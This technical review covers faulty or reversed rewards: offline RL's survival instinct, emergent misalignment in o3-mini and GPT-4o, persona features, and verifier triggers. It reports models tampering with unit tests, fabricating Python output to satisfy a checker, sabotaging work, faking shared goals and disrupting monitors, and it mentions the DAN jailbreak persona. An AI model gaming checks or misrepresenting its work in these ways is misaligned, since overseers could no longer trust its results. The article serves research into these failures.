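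A reversed policy seeks out low scores, so those scores must also be accurate if it is to find the worst text. They may not be when the reward model learns from people's choices of the best continuation. In the training method used by Ziegler and colleagues, each rejection lowers a continuation's score in proportion to the chance the model gave it of being chosen. Once that chance is 1%, further rejections hardly change the score, so the model learns little about the difference between bad and terrible. A reversed policy could exploit the resulting errors and produce text that scores low without being especially bad. Fresh ratings of the policy's own output would correct some of these errors, so careful raters may have made the output of the faulty GPT-2 run worse.

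Something must also keep the output sensible. A KL penalty does this explicitly, but Lambert, whose lecture on KL penalties is mentioned above, says that many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiers now omit it. A sign error in such a run is more likely to produce junk, because nothing holds the policy near natural text and so many outputs count as "incorrect". A short run may still produce fluent text because the policy has not had time to move far from its starting point.

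Finally, the policy must be able to produce the output that the reward favours. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million continuations per run. Text that the original model writes once in 22,000 attempts would appear about 90 times in a run, even if the policy never changed. A graded score can also reward a slightly suggestive continuation more than an innocent one, which can make explicit text more likely in later samples. A model that cannot write working programs cannot learn to write working harmful ones in this way, even if its reward favours them, because it can learn only from the programs it produces.

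## When training from recorded data overrides a reversed reward

An inverted reward often does little damage in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. The faulty GPT-2 run, by contrast, could move toward explicit text because the policy kept writing new samples for the reward model to score. An offline dataset consists of recorded transitions, each containing a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Learning from such records is attractive in fields such as medicine and robotics, where trial and error can do harm.

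### Pessimism

A fixed dataset contains no evidence about the actions it leaves out. If the algorithm overestimates one of them, the policy will choose it, and no new experience will correct the mistake. Online algorithms often overestimate uncertain actions on purpose, because trying them yields information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this optimism is counterproductive offline, where algorithms instead subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. This is called pessimism. In pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the value of action a in state s is

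Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, E[V(s′)] is the estimated average value of the next state and Γ is the penalty.

Suppose one action appears 4 times in the data with an average reward of 0.8, and another appears 400 times with an average of 0.7. After subtracting a penalty of 1/√n for an action that appears n times, their values are 0.3 and 0.65, so the policy picks the better-tested one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that, with this caution, the learned policy can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly.

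The penalty depends on which states and actions the data contain, so reversing the rewards doesn't change its direction. A KL penalty can likewise keep its direction when the reward is flipped. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) relies on the same independence from reward. In its analysis, pessimism keeps the policy within the data regardless of which transitions have reward labels. A bug that also flipped the sign of the penalty, Γ, would turn pessimism into optimism and push the policy toward actions absent from the data.

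### Inverted rewards on robot recordings

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to study how much the rewards in a dataset matter. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. They compared ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice; and the decision transformer, which predicts the action that would lead to a requested return.

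Much of the evidence comes from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert. The "random" recordings come from an untrained policy, the "medium" recordings from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" recordings half from a partly trained policy and half from an expert. The "medium-replay" recordings come from the many policies that a training run passes through. The table compares ATAC with imitation, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards.

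| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, inverted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 72.7 |
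| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

ATAC trained with inverted rewards outscored the recorded behaviour on 13 of the 15 datasets, imitation on 11, and ATAC trained with the true reward on 2. Some of these margins are below one point.

The one-legged hopper produced the strangest result. Its true reward is 1 for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The inverted reward therefore penalizes it for staying upright, and falling over at once would end the penalties. But the hopper that ATAC trained on the medium dataset with inverted rewards stayed up for an average of 998 out of 1,000 steps. The recorded episodes averaged 457 steps, and the agent that ATAC trained on the true reward lasted 808.

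Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, they recorded 10 runs of a scripted solution and 100 runs of the same script with random noise in its movements. With inverted rewards, ATAC succeeded more often than imitation on 9 of the 15 tasks. It succeeded at inserting a peg 92% of the time with inverted rewards, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for imitation. Inverting the reward lowered its success rate at locking a door from 100% to 62%.

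Other researchers had already noticed that rewards sometimes hardly matter offline. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) set every reward in D4RL datasets to zero or to the dataset's average and tested four algorithms, one of which provably becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero. A later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), reports that many agents did as well as with the true rewards, or better. Performance fell on more varied data, including a maze where the recorded agent had travelled between random points. These tests support the finding for uninformative rewards but are weaker evidence about inverted ones.

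An algorithm that learns rewards from human preferences can therefore score well on the D4RL benchmark even if the rewards it learns are wrong. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses other datasets for this reason.

### A grid world where bad episodes end early

Li and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a five-by-five grid. An agent has 20 moves to reach a key while avoiding lava. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key and can then stay there without penalty. Touching lava carries a penalty of 1, and every other move carries a penalty of 0.01. The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stopped as soon as the agent touched lava, so only the episodes that reach the key last all 20 moves.

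An agent trained by imitation copies the most common route and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. An agent trained with PEVI reaches the key and earns the best possible return, 0.92, whether the rewards in the dataset are true, zero, random or inverted.

We can work through PEVI's calculation under the inverted reward, leaving out the penalty for rarely recorded actions, which is unnecessary in this predictable world. Reaching the key gives a reward of −1 and each of the eight moves before it gives 0.01, so the key route is worth −0.92. Reaching the lava gives a reward of 1, but the recording stops there while the agent still has moves left. PEVI has no data about what comes next, so it assigns those remaining moves the lowest possible value. If that value is −20, the lava route is worth about −19, so the key route has the higher value even though the reward for reaching the key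 is negative.

PEVI avoids the lava route only if it assigns a low enough value to the unknown future. At −1, the lava route would be worth about 0 and PEVI would choose it. PEVI stops choosing it once the value falls to a point between −1.9 and −2.

Imitation fails here even though it takes only recorded actions, because those actions lead to a state where the recorded data ends. PEVI avoids this by planning ahead. Planning ahead is also why pessimism can produce a policy better than the average recording, which keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour could not do under a reversed reward.

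The outcome depends just as much on the dataset having no full-length recordings of wandering. Under the inverted reward, 20 moves of aimless wandering would earn 0.20, far more than reaching the key, so a single such recording could change PEVI's choice. The dataset has none because the recording rule cut off any episode that had not reached the key after 19 moves.

### The theorem and its two conditions

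Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other pessimistic algorithms approximately solve a constrained problem:

maximise V(π, s), subject to π never leaving the data,

where s is the training reward. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, though no part of the training reward has to favour survival.

The proof covers every reward function that matches s on the recorded transitions but may be very low elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that does nearly as well as possible on all of them. One of them is s − λc, where λ is large and c is 1 for transitions outside the data and 0 for those in it. A policy that often left the data would do badly on this function, so the algorithm cannot return such a policy.

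Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call data positively biased if, for every training reward in a chosen class, every near-best solution of the constrained problem also has a high true return. If these solutions fall short of the best true return by at most ε, the data are 1/ε-positively biased.

Their theorem assumes that the data include the states and actions of an optimal policy. Informally, if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data have a positive bias, the learned policy is nearly optimal under the true reward, no matter which reward in the class was used for training. The policy also rarely goes outside the data. The remaining error shrinks toward ε as pessimism and the amount of data increase.

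The bias condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that the policies available within the data be good. The theorem still shows that pessimism finds those policies and that some common kinds of data meet the condition. Recordings of an optimal policy meet it because the only way to stay within them is to copy that policy. Recordings that someone stops whenever things go wrong also meet it, because the long episodes are then the good ones. The hopper's medium dataset has this length bias, but the half-cheetah datasets do not, because every episode in them lasts 1,000 steps.

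Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training agents on zero, random and inverted rewards, then dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst result. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium dataset and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert dataset. Calculating the estimate requires the true reward, so a developer cannot use it to check whether an unfamiliar dataset would protect against an unnoticed sign error.

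### Where the protection ends

More varied data give a policy more ways to behave while staying within the recorded data, including bad ones. On the hopper's medium-replay dataset, inverting the reward cut ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting diverse data can backfire when the rewards are unreliable, contrary to the usual advice. Varied data can help when the reward is good. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that an algorithm could learn to schedule jobs better from recordings of random schedules than from narrower recordings. This advantage shrank or reversed when episodes were incomplete or the reward no longer matched the objective.

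How a dataset represents the end of an episode can also decide the result. For the hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept those transitions, the algorithm would have treated a fall as a state where the robot could remain forever, so falling would have counted as staying within the data. In Meta-World, they added an end marker to successful episodes. They acknowledge that without this marker the data generally have no positive bias.

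These edits put knowledge about good and bad outcomes into the datasets, which an accidental sign error would not do. Deleting the falls also explains part of the apparent benefit of inversion. On the hopper's random dataset, the deletion raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which closed about half of the gap to its score of 30.5 with the inverted reward. On the walker's medium dataset, the deletion lowered CQL's score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, so its score of 14.5 with the inverted reward is weak evidence about the effect of inversion.

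The wrong-reward agents also had an advantage because Li and colleagues used the true score to tune the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward. ATAC's best setting was more pessimistic for the inverted reward than for the true one on 10 of the 15 D4RL datasets, and the same on the other 5. A developer who didn't know about the sign error would have no reason to make this adjustment.

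Data with the opposite bias can lead to the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. Suppose the grid-world recordings stopped at the key and the lava episodes continued for all 20 moves. Using the true reward and a value of −20 for an unknown future, PEVI would value the route to the key at about −19 and the lava route at −1.19, so it would choose the lava. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in recorded decisions could persist in a similar way, because relabelling the rewards would not easily remove them.

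Safe recordings do not guarantee safe behaviour in practice either. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed every transition that incurred a safety cost from 16 robot-navigation datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's costs were roughly three to six times the limit. Part of the reason may be the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which the theorem does not account for.

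Online learning has no such protection. An online agent in the grid could step into the lava, find that it can keep moving and collect the inverted reward. The language models in the GRPO experiments likewise produced their own wrong answers and received rewards for them.

Language models can also learn from fixed data, often pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. These datasets include the rejected answers, so if someone swapped the labels, a model could stay within the data and still learn to give bad answers. A dataset of only good answers would offer more protection, because a reversed reward could at worst favour the least good of them. Li and colleagues see a use for such data where collecting bad examples would be objectionable, as with hateful speech.

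### The policy still follows the reversed reward

On the half-cheetah's medium-expert dataset, inverted rewards changed what the algorithms learned, but only within limits. Half of the recordings come from a partly trained policy that scores 40.7 and half from an expert that scores 88.1. All of them run for 1,000 steps, so pessimism allows the agent to copy either policy. With inverted rewards, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, CQL 42.4 and IQL 37.9, so all four learned to run about as badly as the weaker policy. CQL scored 81.2 with zero rewards, so its low score came from the reversal and not merely from the loss of information.

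The decision transformer is an exception, scoring 78.3 with inverted rewards and 78.8 with true ones. Li and colleagues suggest that it reacts so little to rewards because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

The walker's behavior shows both influences. Trained with inverted rewards on the medium-expert dataset, ATAC kept it upright for all 1,000 steps, but it scored only 72.7, the same as without any expert recordings. It stayed up because of ATAC's pessimism and walked slowly because the inverted reward favored low speed. Even the hopper's high score on the medium dataset fits this pattern. It earned about 13% less per step than the agent trained with the true reward and scored higher only because it stayed up longer.

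Inverting the reward still reverses the ranking of policies, but a pessimistic algorithm excludes most of them, so the ranking matters only among those that remain. If the algorithm keeps the policy within the data, inversion can lower the true return by at most the difference between the best and worst policies that stay there. That difference is at least 47 points for the half-cheetah's mixed recordings and close to zero for recordings of a single expert.

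## What else changes in a model rewarded for wrong or harmful answers

A policy's reward depends only on its answers to the training prompts. Suppose a reversed reward gives a model high scores for wrong answers to 6,000 questions about car maintenance. Two policies that answer these questions identically get the same return, even if one of them also tells people who need money to rob a bank. The claim that a reversed reward reverses the policy therefore depends on the premise that a policy learns only what increases its reward.

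Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and others described it in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write programs with security holes and it gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward.

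### Rewarding o3-mini for being wrong

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a reward alone can have the same effect. They used the ordinary version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a "helpful-only" version trained without any safety data. Each run used 6,000 synthetic prompts from one domain: programming, health, law or car maintenance. They had another model, o1, grade the answers, with instructions to reward insecure code or inaccurate advice, or the opposite in the control runs.

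They then asked each trained model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the misalignment score is the share of answers that got a 4 or 5. The researchers replaced refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers with new samples.

Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% before training, and the control runs never became misaligned. With the reversed graders, every model but one eventually earned nearly the full reward and became more misaligned as training went on. The exception was the ordinary o3-mini trained on health advice, whose run collapsed without earning a high reward or becoming misaligned. Wang and colleagues call the misalignment significant in many domains, but they give the rates only in a chart. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

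Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the researchers measured the last one with at most 5% garbled or off-topic answers, or at most 15% if refusals and absurd answers counted too. The results therefore apply to a model that a developer might still use. They are less informative about what a reversed reward does if training continues.

The models' written reasoning gives a clue to what changed. The original o3-mini often writes that it is ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad advice mentioned other characters on many more prompts, including "AntiGPT" and "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. When asked about gender roles, a helpful-only model rewarded for insecure code wrote that it would answer as a "bad boy persona" and gave a sexist reply. The faulty GPT-2 run produced explicit text because that text earned the reward,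 whereas o3-mini was never rewarded for sexist replies, because its grader saw only code.

Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar result in more domains. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after imitating incorrect answers in any of eight fields of advice, including maths and career development. Another model, prompted to be wrong, had written those answers, so GPT-4o might have picked up malice from their wording. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward is a single number. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

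### Rewarding cheating instead of wrong answers

The o1 grader reversed only part of the true objective. An assistant's answers should be accurate, but they should also be clear, relevant and decent, and even a perfect reversal of accuracy doesn't reverse those other qualities. The grader for insecure code also rewarded a specific kind of answer. Unlike an inverted unit test, it should score a working program with a security hole higher than gibberish.

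A policy can also exploit a gap in a reward that is not reversed. Wang and colleagues tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the unit tests on its programming tasks. Its grader did not detect this, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. The weak grader still accepted honest solutions, so cheating could lower J toward zero by raising the false-positive rate but could not make it negative.

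Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely than the honest one to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more willing to remove safety checks when they conflicted with its task.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, Anthropic, November 2025) reports much broader effects from the same kind of fault. The researchers told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or by training it on made-up documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's real training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' goals.

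Open models have given weaker results. In experiments from 2026, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models learned to cheat in most settings on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. They became misaligned only in some runs, mostly on two tests of whether they would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were then trained on a wider range of loopholes, without any description of the cheats. They learned to cheat and also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but Anthropic's tests found almost no new misalignment. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after supervised fine-tuning.

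Cheating on tests therefore causes emergent misalignment less reliably than imitating harmful answers does. It is hard to say why Anthropic's result was so much stronger, because the model, the tasks, the number of loopholes and the advance descriptions all differed between these experiments.

### A narrow rule or a general character?

Wang and colleagues propose that a model rewarded for wrong answers about cars adopts a general character rather than learning the narrow rule "be wrong about cars". A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, including malicious ones. Malicious characters often give wrong answers, so training for wrong answers strengthens such a character, along with its other habits.

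A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a model answers as a malicious character with probability w and as a careful one otherwise. The malicious character is wrong 90% of the time and the careful one 5%. If wrong answers earn 1 and right ones 0, the expected reward is

R = 0.9 · w + 0.05 · (1 − w).

Training can raise R in three ways. The table compares how fast a small gradient step along each would raise R, with w = 0.01 and a separate adjustable log-odds for each way.

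| What training changes | Slope of R | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious character's share, on all prompts | 0.0084 | 1 |
| The careful character's error rate, on all car questions together | 0.047 | 31 |
| The careful character's error rate, on each of 6,000 questions separately | 0.047 / 6,000 each | 0.005 |

Adopting a general character is a much better solution for the model than learning 6,000 separate mistakes, but a single rule covering all car questions would be better still. If that rule were as easy to adjust as the choice of character, the model should learn it first. Emergent misalignment therefore suggests that a language model has a convenient internal control for character but no equally convenient one for being wrong about cars.

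Experiments with supervised fine-tuning support this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by trying different learning schedules. None of their strong runs kept better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

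The helpful-only o3-mini may have changed more because it started with a higher w. In the calculation, raising w from 1% to 5% makes the malicious character's share grow about 23 times as fast at the start, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already gives. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where safety training made little difference. But both versions of o3-mini started with a misalignment score of 0%, so nobody has measured a difference in w between them.

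Reinforcement learning also took many more steps than supervised fine-tuning to produce misalignment. In the example, only about 6% of the model's answers are wrong at first, so the reward has few wrong answers to reinforce, whereas a supervised dataset of bad advice contains only wrong answers.

### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues searched for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each a direction in the space of possible activations. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

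Ten features most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest one responds most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced malicious answers, almost to none for the model trained on insecure code but by less for the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

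In another test, adding the toxic persona feature to the original model, with no other change, made the incorrect advice in every training set more probable and almost all the sets of correct advice less probable. Training can therefore improve the model's fit to the bad answers by strengthening the persona, as the proposed explanation requires.

The character also seems to exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before training any misaligned model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

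There is probably more than one such character. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or suggest violating someone's privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

All this evidence about internal features comes from supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the best evidence is that o3-mini mentions other characters in its reasoning. Anthropic's study provides indirect evidence, because telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment, even though the reward still favoured cheating. Permission to cheat might affect a model's idea of its own character, but it would not affect a narrow rule about tests. The open-model experiments did not clearly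 reproduce the reduction, and in one comparison misalignment was highest with the prompts that invited cheating.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which the model loses the ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes a test that would combine harmful training with a second objective that preserves the model's questionnaire answers when it plays various characters. If the model's default character still became harmful while the others stayed distinct, the shift would not require that loss.

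### Does the model still know the right answers?

A third explanation is that training for wrong answers simply damages the model. The misalignment score is meant to exclude this by leaving out garbled answers, and the collapsed health run shows that a failed run does not automatically score as malicious. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* provides stronger evidence against this explanation, from supervised fine-tuning. It describes models trained on data such as bad medical advice that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 67% for the earlier insecure-code models.

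A model can still write coherently after losing knowledge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and that it changes substantially when a different judge rates the same answers. The paper therefore measures capability separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

Some apparent misalignment comes from damage to the model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, some versions became incoherent and misaligned at the same time, within 5 to 10 steps. Datasets of correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same effect, and the toxic persona stayed mostly inactive. Among checkpoints that met the coherence limit, misalignment was below 1%. This damage seems to be a separate problem that produces a similar misalignment score.

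Multiple-choice questions could show whether a model trained on a reversed reward still knows the right answers. With four options, a model that had forgotten its medical knowledge would be right about 25% of the time. A model that was right only 2% of the time would have to know the correct answers to avoid them so consistently.

Retraining is another way to test whether a model has lost the ability to behave well. If it recovers after a few examples, it probably never lost that ability, since so few examples could hardly have taught it from nothing. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0% in a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

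The recovery was less complete on other measures, and some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model that recovered through training on health advice wrote more insecure code than the one that recovered through secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general character but left part of the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which suggests that the original training had taught both.

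Quick recovery may also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again, and they report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore have been a change in writing style. Answer lengths are worth checking in the GPT-4o experiment too.

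These recovery experiments all used supervised fine-tuning throughout. A more direct test for reversed rewards would be to retrain the misaligned o3-mini models on a few hundred correct answers.

### How faithful is the policy to the reversed reward?

A policy can learn to earn nearly all of a reversed reward on its training task, as the o3-mini models did. The models also gave malicious answers to prompts outside that task. Those answers didn't change how much reward the models earned, and the reward affected them only through the weights that the models use for all prompts.

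The policy is also far from a complete opposite of the original helpful assistant, which would give bad answers to every question. Emergent misalignment varies widely from question to question, and the misaligned models kept writing readable text that addressed the question, which a complete reversal would not encourage.

The sign of J cannot predict this wider behaviour, because a minority of bad examples can cause it, at least in supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was fine-tuned on was subtly wrong, although with code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. If reinforcement learning works similarly, a grader that is reversed for a few kinds of question could change how a model behaves more widely while its average accuracy keeps rising.

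Good behaviour may spread in the same way. In 2026, OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning on beneficial traits in one domain, such as health, improves behaviour in others, and it does, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. If so, a correct reward would also improve behaviour it doesn't measure, and accidentally reversing it would remove that improvement as well as the intended gain in accuracy.

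## Errors that a policy or an attacker can exploit

The bad-mass equation assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. If they also depend on something else the policy can control, such as whether the response contains a particular word, training can ruin a model even if J never becomes negative.

### A word that makes any answer count

Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added errors to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The models started at 21% and 16% accuracy, measured with the sampling settings used in training.

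| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
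| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "Certainly" rule, the models began their responses with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With the "python" rule, they wrote something like Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output.

The 64.3% is less impressive than it seems, because untrained Qwen already scores 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

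### How accuracy can fall while J is positive

Under both word rules, a correct answer always earns a reward of 1, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. Accuracy should then rise or stay the same, according to the bad-mass equation.

Suppose a policy answers in two styles. Its step-by-step answers are right 20% of the time, and its code answers are never right but always contain "python".

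| Share of code answers | Accuracy | Mean training reward | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

This verifier would look nearly perfect in an audit before training. The false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently gives, and training changes which wrong answers it gives. The policy learns to answer with code more often because code earns a reward of 1 every time, while a step-by-step answer earns 0.2 on average.

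Yet the verifier never scores a wrong answer above a right one; at worst it scores them equally. If training could adjust each response separately, using the exponential update from the five-response example, accuracy a would change at the rate a(1 − a)J, which is never negative here. The collapse therefore also depends on responses sharing weights, which prevents training from adjusting them separately. A model can switch to writing code on every problem at once far more easily than it can learn to add long decimals.

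J can also rise during training. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English, so J started close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

### Which triggers do damage

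"Certainly" and "python" differ in the behaviour that comes with them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain the trigger t,

where A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same problem. Writing code would have had a positive value for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where it went with higher accuracy.

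They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of these runs show the main patterns.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
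| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

When the phrase "reason step by" earned the reward, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. When the phrase was "let me verify", which was associated with wrong answers, the model stopped using it and learned to add almost as well as with a perfect verifier. The last two phrases became more common along with correct answers, until nearly every response contained them. Every response then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped early.

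Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the table suggests that multiplying is a mistake, because the least harmful phrase has a product in the middle of the range. It seems safer to treat the factors separately, with frequency affecting whether a trigger takes hold and conditional advantage affecting what happens to accuracy if it does.

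When the "python" rule applied to only half of the responses containing that word, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs.

Comparing average rewards explains it better. If the rule applies with probability f, wrong code answers earn f on average, while step-by-step answers earn an average reward equal to their accuracy. At f = 0.5, wrong code answers no longer earn more once the model gets half of its step-by-step answers right. An unreliable rule also gives the model some incentive to be correct when it writes code, since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns only f on average. This may be why Qwen's accuracy at f = 0.8 fell and then partly recovered after about 100 steps.

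A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well the trained model performs, even for a single type of error. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models were worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate.

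The same fault can be harmless with another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier worked like a perfect one for it.

### Wrong rewards that help

Some wrong rewards speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. It compares training on these rewards with training on a faulty version that also gives the mediocre response −1.

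In this model, a response's logit, the score that determines its probability, grows at the rate π(y) · A(y), its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response starts at 1%, a mediocre one at 20%, and many bad ones share the rest. The mean true reward is −0.62, so the best response has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. Their logits therefore grow at rates of 0.016 and 0.284. The mediocre response's logit grows so much faster that the best response loses probability.

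The policy then stalls because, as the probability of the mediocre response approaches 100%, the mean reward approaches 0.8, the advantage of the best response shrinks to 0.2, and the policy almost never gives that response. With the faulty reward, the starting growth rates are 0.020 for the best response and −0.004 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

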